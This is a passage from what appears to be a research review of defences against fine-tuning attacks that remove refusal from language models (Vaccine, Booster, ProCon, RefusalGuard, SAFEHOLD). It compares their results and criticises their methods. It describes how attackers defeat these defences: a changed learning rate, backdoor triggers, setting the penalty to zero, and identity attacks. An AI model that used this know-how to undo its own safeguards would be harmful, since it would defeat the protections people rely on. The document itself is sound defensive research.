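Five of the evaluations that include Vaccine share one condition, a 7- or 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, with 10% harmful data and film reviews as the rest. Their harmful scores can be set side by side:

| Evaluation | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vaccine*, Llama-2 | 55.2 | 48.2 | not tested |
| *Booster*, Llama-2 | 33.7 | 28.3 | 8.3 |
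| Wang and colleagues, Llama-2 | 55.5 | 53.8 | 49.5 |
| Chen and colleagues, all weights trained | 32.9 | 27.7 | 25.9 |
| Lu and colleagues, Llama-3.1 | 67.8 | 61.4 | 59.8 |

Vaccine's benefit is small but fairly consistent, between 2 and 7 points. Booster's large advantage appears only in its developers' own test. Wang and colleagues, who did not find that advantage, report mostly the same settings but twice the learning rate during fine-tuning. They also gave Booster 1,000 harmful examples instead of 5,000, but that probably matters little, since 50 were enough in the original test. If the learning rate explains the difference, an attacker could defeat Booster by changing that one setting. *Antibody* (2026), which proposes another defence, likewise notes that some methods may work only with particular fine-tuning settings.

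On other tasks and test prompts, the defences sometimes made models more harmful. When Chen and colleagues used everyday instructions as the harmless data, the harmful score was 30.5 with ordinary safety training, 32.5 with Vaccine and 40.2 with Booster. Wang and colleagues tested a Vaccine model on two other sets of harmful requests after an attack with 5% harmful data. It complied with fewer Sorry-Bench requests than the ordinary model (34.3% against 45.2%), but its harmful score on AdvBench was higher (25.2 against 7.5). When the attack data came from a different source, Vaccine had the lower score on AdvBench too (48.7 against 74.6). If the defences made models generally tolerant of drift, the results should be more consistent.

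Lu and colleagues also tested a backdoor attack, in which the model learns to comply only when a prompt contains a hidden trigger. The Vaccine model's harmful score was 2.3 without the trigger and 67.2 with it, slightly higher than the ordinary model's 65.7. Vaccine trains the model to withstand disturbances to the representations of ordinary harmful prompts, and the trigger may move a prompt's representation beyond the range of those disturbances. Measuring drift only on ordinary prompts could therefore miss such an attack. However, Lu and colleagues propose a competing defence, and they used the recommended settings for Vaccine and Booster without retuning them for Llama-3.1, which may have put both at a disadvantage.

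Hossain and colleagues did retune Booster, and they also searched for the best attack settings. They first used a weak attack with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. On their scale from 0 to 1, tuned Booster lowered harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.56 to 0.41 for the base version of Llama-3-8B. Against full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, every version they tried scored at least 0.82. T-Vaccine with its default settings did no better. Attacks still made the Llama models harmful, and T-Vaccine cut their scores on a difficult knowledge test to between 7% and 9%, about what guessing would achieve.

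They also tested two published models with defences closer to the drift account. The first used latent adversarial training, which has the same min-max objective as Vaccine but searches for each disturbance in several steps instead of one. The second used ReFAT, which simulates the removal of the refusal direction during safety training so that the model learns to refuse without it. Neither was among the defences that improved even partially under attack. If fine-tuning removed refusal only by suppressing the refusal direction, ReFAT should have helped considerably.

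These failures don't refute the drift account, because the attacker can change the weights that provide the tolerance. Suppose a model refuses when its projection is above 2, and safety training lowers this threshold to 1. An attack that reduces the projection from 4 to 1.5 would no longer succeed by drift alone. But the same fine-tuning could raise the threshold back to 2, and the model would comply. To test whether the tolerance survives, researchers would have to add the same disturbance to the defended model's representations before and after the attack and compare how often it refuses.

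## Does holding representations in place preserve refusal?

In most tests, models lose less refusal when a training penalty keeps their representations from moving along refusal-related directions. In the cleanest of these experiments, the loss of refusal disappeared as the penalty grew. This is better evidence of cause than a correlation, because the researchers set the strength of the penalty themselves. But a penalty can also make a model learn less of everything in its training data, which could itself preserve refusal. The researchers who built these defences haven't ruled this out by restraining an unrelated direction just as strongly.

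### ProCon: penalising change in projection

Du and colleagues followed their measurements of rotation with a defence called ProCon, short for projection constraint. Before fine-tuning, they run the training examples through the aligned model and record how far each answer token's vector extends along the refusal direction at every layer. During fine-tuning, they penalise any change in those projections:

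$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_{l}\sum_{j}\big|\hat r^{(l)\top}x_j^{(l)}-\hat r^{(l)\top}x_{0,j}^{(l)}\big|\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the usual error on the training answers, $x_{0,j}^{(l)}$ is the aligned model's vector for answer token $j$ at layer $l$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty doesn't limit how far the vectors can move at right angles to the refusal direction. Vectors get longer with depth, so the later layers probably contribute most of the sum.

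One version keeps a mild penalty ($\alpha$ of 0.1 or 0.2) throughout training. Another starts with a strong penalty (1 or 2) for about four epochs on Llama models, then trains for ten epochs with no penalty. The strong penalty comes first because the refusal direction rotates most in the first epoch. Du and colleagues also tried adding 1,000 safety examples to the data.

For the attack, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the reasoning problems and dialogues they had used to measure rotation, plus 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The table gives the attack success rate over six sets of test prompts. It also gives the average harmfulness rating, from 1 to 5, separately for the two sets of plain requests and the four sets of jailbreaks.

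| Training | Attack success | Rating, plain requests | Rating, jailbreaks | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 6.1% | 1.02 | 1.30 | 41.6% |
| No defence | 67.1% | 2.96 | 4.16 | 66.6% |
| Constant constraint | 56.0% | 2.97 | 3.97 | 65.6% |
| Strong early constraint | 39.8% | 2.21 | 2.33 | 66.8% |
| Safety data only | 46.4% | 1.44 | 3.92 | 65.0% |
| Constant constraint and safety data | 21.6% | 1.35 | 2.02 | 66.4% |
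| Strong early constraint and safety data | 15.2% | 1.32 | 1.75 | 66.6% |

(The text of the paper credits the strong early constraint with the same improvement as the constant one, but the paper's own table shows that it was more than twice as large.)

The averages obscure a sharp difference between plain harmful requests and jailbreaks. On plain requests, the simplest test of whether a model has kept its refusals, the constant constraint made no difference to the ratings, and safety data accounted for nearly all of the improvement in the combined versions. On jailbreaks, safety data alone barely helped, and most of the improvement came from the constraint. The 15.2% therefore does not measure the effect of holding the projection by itself.

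It is also odd that the strong early constraint worked better than the constant one, because once it was lifted, the model trained on the 100 attack examples ten more times with its projections free to move. Du and colleagues suggest that the early part of training is the most dangerous. In tests without attack data, keeping a light penalty after the early stage changed attack success by only about three points in either direction, which fits this explanation. But they also say that the early stage adds little to task performance, so the model must still have had much to learn when the penalty was lifted. Perhaps the model learns the format of the data during the early stage in a way that doesn't affect refusal, and later training continues in the same way.

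Without attack data, the constant constraint lowered attack success from 61.2% to 28.8% in Llama-2 and from 69.1% to 36.3% in Qwen2, but only from 71.3% to 62.7% in Llama-3. Penalising the last layer alone was less effective in all three models. This would be expected if a late layer can cancel an earlier shift, because the last layer's projection then looks normal while the layers in between receive altered input.

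Du and colleagues confirmed that ProCon reduced the rotation of the refusal direction, especially in the later layers. They checked this only in the runs without attack data, so it is still an assumption that ProCon also reduced the rotation under attack.

### RefusalGuard: penalising edits inside the refusal subspace

RefusalGuard, the defence that Asif and Amiri propose, gives a cleaner test. It builds on ReFT, so the model's weights stay frozen. The penalty applies to the part of each edit that lies in the aligned model's refusal subspace:

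$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{l}\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\frac{1}{|P_l|}\sum_{p\in P_l}\big\lVert B_0^{(l)}B_0^{(l)\top}\big(\tilde h_p^{(l)}-h_p^{(l)}\big)\big\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

Here $h$ is the vector before the edit, $\tilde h$ is the vector after it, and $P_l$ is the set of token positions edited at layer $l$. Multiplying by $B_0B_0^{\top}$ keeps only the component inside the subspace. With $\lambda=0$ the method is ordinary ReFT, so the penalty is the only difference between the defended runs and a run without it.

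Asif and Amiri trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at six strengths:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace drift | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Attack success rate | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Utility | 0.781 | 0.779 | 0.776 | 0.772 | 0.764 | 0.749 |

Every increase in the penalty lowered both drift and attack success. At the highest strength, attack success returned to the aligned model's starting rate of 7%. The weakest penalty removed 14 of the 34 points of damage with almost no loss of utility. Training time can't explain this pattern, though it could explain the trend in the checkpoint series.

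The penalty therefore caused the improvement, and the most plausible explanation is that it reduced drift in the refusal subspace. But the result may not carry over to ordinary attacks, because they also change the layers that use the edited vectors. If those layers stop responding to the refusal direction, holding the projection steady won't preserve refusal.

The paper's headline comparison is much less informative because it changes the training method as well as adding the penalty. After training on ten harmful examples, Llama had an attack success rate of only 0.9% to 2.0% with RefusalGuard, far below the rate after the LoRA attack, but ReFT without a penalty had already done much less damage than LoRA. The low rates also conflict with the harmfulness ratings in the same table. On one set of prompts, 98% of RefusalGuard's answers counted as refusals, yet 33% received the maximum or near-maximum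 harmfulness rating. Either many answers opened as refusals and then gave harmful content, or one of the two judges was unreliable. By these ratings, RefusalGuard still helps, since the share was 66% with LoRA, but it falls well short of preserving the aligned model's behaviour. If the sweep counted refusals the same way, its attack success rates may be too low as well.

### The safety-direction penalty

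Zhu and colleagues built a similar penalty for the two Qwen2.5 models that became less safe after fine-tuning on harmless reasoning problems. At each step they run the same training text through the model with the LoRA adapter on and off, take the difference between the two vectors, and penalise its squared component along the safety direction $\hat S_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\frac{\gamma}{|M|}\sum_{l\in M}\Big(\hat S_l^{\top}\big(x_1^{(l)}-x_0^{(l)}\big)\Big)^2$$

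The penalty covers only a chosen set of layers, $M$. In the 7-billion-parameter model, penalising layers 15 to 19 lowered the share of harmful answers from 25.3% to 11.3%, slightly below its level before fine-tuning. In the 3-billion-parameter model, penalising layers 20 to 26 lowered the share only from 20.3% to 18.7%. Representations in those layers barely moved, but those in later layers moved as far from refusal as they did without the penalty. When Zhu and colleagues extended the penalty to layers 19 to 32, the share fell to 10.0%, its level before fine-tuning.

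On the face of it, this is a neat confirmation of the drift account: refusal returned only when the displacement was gone from the later layers too. Several other results make it less convincing. The less safe of the two penalised 7-billion-parameter models, with 19.3% harmful answers, was the one whose penalty covered more layers (15 to 23), although the wider penalty removed nearly all the displacement in the added layers. And in the smaller model, more restraint didn't mean more safety:

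| Penalty weight $\gamma$ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 20.3% | 7.7% | 10.3% | 18.0% | 10.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |

The gap between 7.7% and 18.0% is nearly four standard errors with 300 prompts, so the choice of prompts doesn't explain it. Differences between training runs might explain it, because each setting has only one run. Zhu and colleagues also chose the layers and the weight after seeing results on the same 300 prompts used for the final scores.

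What the penalised models actually wrote is more troubling. After fine-tuning without the penalty, the larger model reasoned at length on 60% of harmful prompts. With the penalty, it did so on only 18%, but those answers were no safer (42% harmful, compared with 39%). If answers without reasoning stayed as safe as before (4.2% harmful), the drop in reasoning alone would bring the total to

$$0.18\times 42\%+0.82\times 4.2\%\approx 11\%,$$

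which is almost exactly the observed 11.3%. The penalty seems to have kept the model from carrying its new habit over to harmful prompts, without making that habit any safer.

The smaller model still reasoned on every prompt. Its share of harmful answers fell to 10.0%, but much of this recovery came from counting repetitive loops as refusals. Of the 270 answers counted as refusals, 181 were loops, and 56 of those contained some harmful content before the text broke off. Only 89 of the 300 answers were short refusals or reasoning that ended in a refusal.

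*Safety Offset Learning* (2026), which also studies how harmless fine-tuning damages safety, describes a related problem in one of its own experiments. A model that refuses everything passes every safety test, so its score can't show why safety survived. Accuracy on reasoning problems rules this out for ProCon and RefusalGuard, and largely rules it out for the larger Qwen model. The smaller Qwen model scored 25.9% on a four-option science test, which is close to guessing, but it had scored only 29.7% before any fine-tuning.

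### Which prompts a constraint reaches

All three penalties act on the training text, but what matters is how the model represents harmful requests from future users. Zhu and colleagues argue that the restraint carries over to these requests because a LoRA adapter changes the weights in the same way for every input, but the effect of that same change depends on the input.

Suppose an adapter adds $v^{\top}x$ to the projection on the refusal direction, with $v=(0,-1)$. A maths problem at $x=(5,0)$ doesn't move, so its penalty is zero. A harmful request at $x=(1,3)$ moves by −3 along the refusal direction. An adapter can therefore have zero penalty on every maths problem in the training set and still push harmful requests towards compliance.

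The restraint carried over well to harmful test prompts in the Qwen models, where displacement was near zero in the penalised layers. It may carry over less well in ProCon. The constant constraint lowered attack success by 11 points on its own, but by 25 points when the training data also contained safety examples. With those examples, the penalty also applies to harmful requests with safe answers, so we would expect this pattern if the constraint mostly holds representations in place for the kinds of text in the training data. Du and colleagues give a similar reason for adding the safety examples. The 100 attack examples are also harmful requests, but their compliant answers lie on the other side of the refusal direction.

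### SAFEHOLD: less rotation without a penalty on angles

SAFEHOLD, the defence in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, works from the opposite end. It constrains only what the model outputs. The provider picks eight harmful prompts and one fixed refusal, and adds two terms to the customer's training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+0.6\cdot\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\,\Vert\,q_i)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}$$

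The middle term compares the current model's probabilities for the first answer token, $p_i$, with the aligned model's, $q_i$, and is zero when they are identical. The last term is the error in predicting the whole refusal, token by token. No term in the loss measures hidden representations or angles.

The researchers fine-tuned five code-writing models on 300 harmful examples. On three sets of harmful coding requests, the average attack success rate was 95.1% without a defence and 23.1% with SAFEHOLD. SAFEHOLD also reduced the mean rotation of the harmfulness direction from 54.4° to 20.4°.

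The models that kept refusing also showed less rotation, but reduced drift in a defended model is only weak evidence that the reduction protected it. Here, the training preserved the refusals, which plausibly limited the drift, since representations need to change less when the same prompts keep producing the same outputs. The same caveat applies to the rotation figures for ProCon.

The models defended with SAFEHOLD were far safer than the aligned models they started from, which had an average attack success rate of 52.0% on these requests. Their behaviour changed a great deal, although the direction rotated by only 20°.

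The ablations show that the start of an answer guarantees little about the rest. Attack success was 71.9% with the first-token term alone, 43.3% with training on the refusal alone, and 61.7% with the first-token term plus training on only the refusal's opening word. In a separate test on a fine-tuned Qwen model, the answers to 32 harmful prompts each had at least a 90% probability of starting with a refusal, but 22 of them still went on to harmful content. A defence that holds representations steady only at the last prompt token could fail in the same way.

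Measuring the rotation in each of these versions would be an easy next step. If rotation rose and fell with attack success across all of them, the case for a link would be stronger, but the result would not show which causes the other.

### Could the penalties just slow learning?

A model that learns nothing from harmful data keeps its refusals, so any penalty that impedes training could look like a successful defence, regardless of which direction it protects.

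Du and colleagues found that a strong constraint throughout training made models safer but reduced their gains on the reasoning task. After the ten-example attack, Llama scored 67.0% on maths problems with RefusalGuard and 76.0% with LoRA. The model could not have learned maths from ten harmful examples, so this gap looks more like damage to its existing ability than a failure to learn.

Other results count against the simplest version of the objection. With ProCon's strong early constraint, reasoning accuracy was 66.8%, the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. When Asif and Amiri fine-tuned Llama on harmless maths, medical questions or general instructions, RefusalGuard scored within about two points of LoRA on the task, and attack success was 3.5% to 5.5%, compared with 33% to 39.5% for LoRA. These models seem to have learned their tasks, although Asif and Amiri don't list accuracy before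 fine-tuning, which would show how much there was to learn. General restraint has also failed where one would expect it to help. When Lu and colleagues penalised total movement across all layers, their model still became harmful.

Still, success on maths problems is weak evidence that the model learned the attack examples. The most direct check is to compare the model's error on the harmful training answers with and without the penalty, but none of the studies of these penalties reports this. Even that comparison would need careful interpretation, because the drift account also implies that compliant answers are hard to learn for a model held in its refusing state. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test whether restraining some other direction has the same effect.

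Researchers already use this kind of control when steering a finished model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares adding a refusal direction with adding random unit vectors, and finds that the increase in refusals depends on the direction. Du and colleagues, Asif and Amiri, and Zhu and colleagues report no equivalent control for training.

Random directions would not be an adequate control, though. In the ReFT run without a penalty, 46% of the update's length lay inside the refusal subspace by the end of training, or about 21% of its squared length. Four random directions out of 4,096 would contain about 0.1% of the squared length. Penalising them would barely affect training, so the defence would fail whether or not the refusal directions matter. A fair control would penalise directions outside the refusal subspace along which the undefended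 model moved just as far, with the strength adjusted so that both penalties removed the same amount of movement. If the model then kept its refusals only when the penalty covered the refusal subspace, that would be strong evidence that the direction matters.

SWAT, an earlier defence from Du and colleagues' group, is a rough stand-in for such a control. It also has a special early stage, but that stage concentrates learning in parts of the network that affect safety less and doesn't use the refusal direction. With attack data, SWAT lowered the attack success rate to 53.4%, compared with 39.8% for ProCon's strong early constraint. In Llama-3 without attack data, SWAT did better, at 31.4% against ProCon's 37.9%. A careful start to training may therefore account for a good part of ProCon's benefit, and the refusal direction may add to it in some models.

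It would also help to know whether a defended model still refuses by the same means. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets out a way to find out. At each checkpoint it recomputes the refusal direction $\hat r$, records its length and its angle to the original, and then removes it from the model's representations and measures the relative drop in refusals:

$$\Delta_{\text{refusal}}=1-\frac{\text{refusal rate with }\hat r\text{ removed}}{\text{refusal rate}}$$

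A model that refuses 90% of harmful prompts normally and 18% with the direction removed scores 0.8, so most of its refusals depend on that direction. If a ProCon model's direction rotated only slightly but its score was near zero, the constraint would have preserved a direction that its refusals no longer depended on.

### Restoring representations after the attack

Constraints test whether refusal survives without drift. Lee and colleagues instead restored the representations after an attack on Llama-3.1-8B. Inserting the aligned model's whole vector restored nearly all refusals, but adding back just the refusal direction reached only 37%.

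That 37% seems hard to reconcile with RefusalGuard, where protecting a few refusal-related directions in nearly the same model prevented almost all the loss. The results are compatible if the attack on Lee and colleagues' model also damaged the layers that use the refusal signal. ReFT leaves those layers frozen. Four directions may also carry information that a single direction lacks. Applying RefusalGuard's penalty during a LoRA attack would help decide between these explanations.

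*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) makes a more permanent repair, but to a model fine-tuned on medical data rather than harmful data. It takes the refusal direction from the original Llama-2-7B-Chat and builds it into the weights of one layer of the fine-tuned model. The attack success rate of GCG, a jailbreak that appends an automatically optimised string to the request, fell from 31 to 4. However, the medical model's attack success rate on the plain test was already zero, so there was no lost refusal to restore on that test. Adding the direction also isn't the same as returning each prompt's representation to its old position.

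### Who can impose a constraint

These defences work only if whoever runs the fine-tuning includes the penalty. A company that fine-tunes models on customers' data can do that, and SAFEHOLD assumes this setting, in which the customer controls the examples and the provider controls the training. The extra training time seems acceptable. Zhu and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning the larger Qwen model on one graphics processor takes about 20 hours with the penalty and 15 without it, though for the smaller model the time rose from one hour to four.

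An attacker who has the weights can leave out the penalty by setting $\lambda$ to zero, which brings back the 41% attack success rate in Asif and Amiri's sweep. Switching to LoRA does even more damage. Defences such as Vaccine are at least built into the weights, though a determined attacker can usually overcome them with further training.

A customer who can't change the loss can still choose the training data, as in the identity attack, which needs no harmful examples and moves the representations of harmful prompts much less than an explicit attack does. Du and colleagues, Asif and Amiri, and Zhu and colleagues don't report testing their penalties against this attack. If it works by a shift along the refusal direction that all prompts share, a constraint on projection should stop it. If it instead overrides refusal near the output, the penalty could stay low while the model learned to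 comply with harmful requests.
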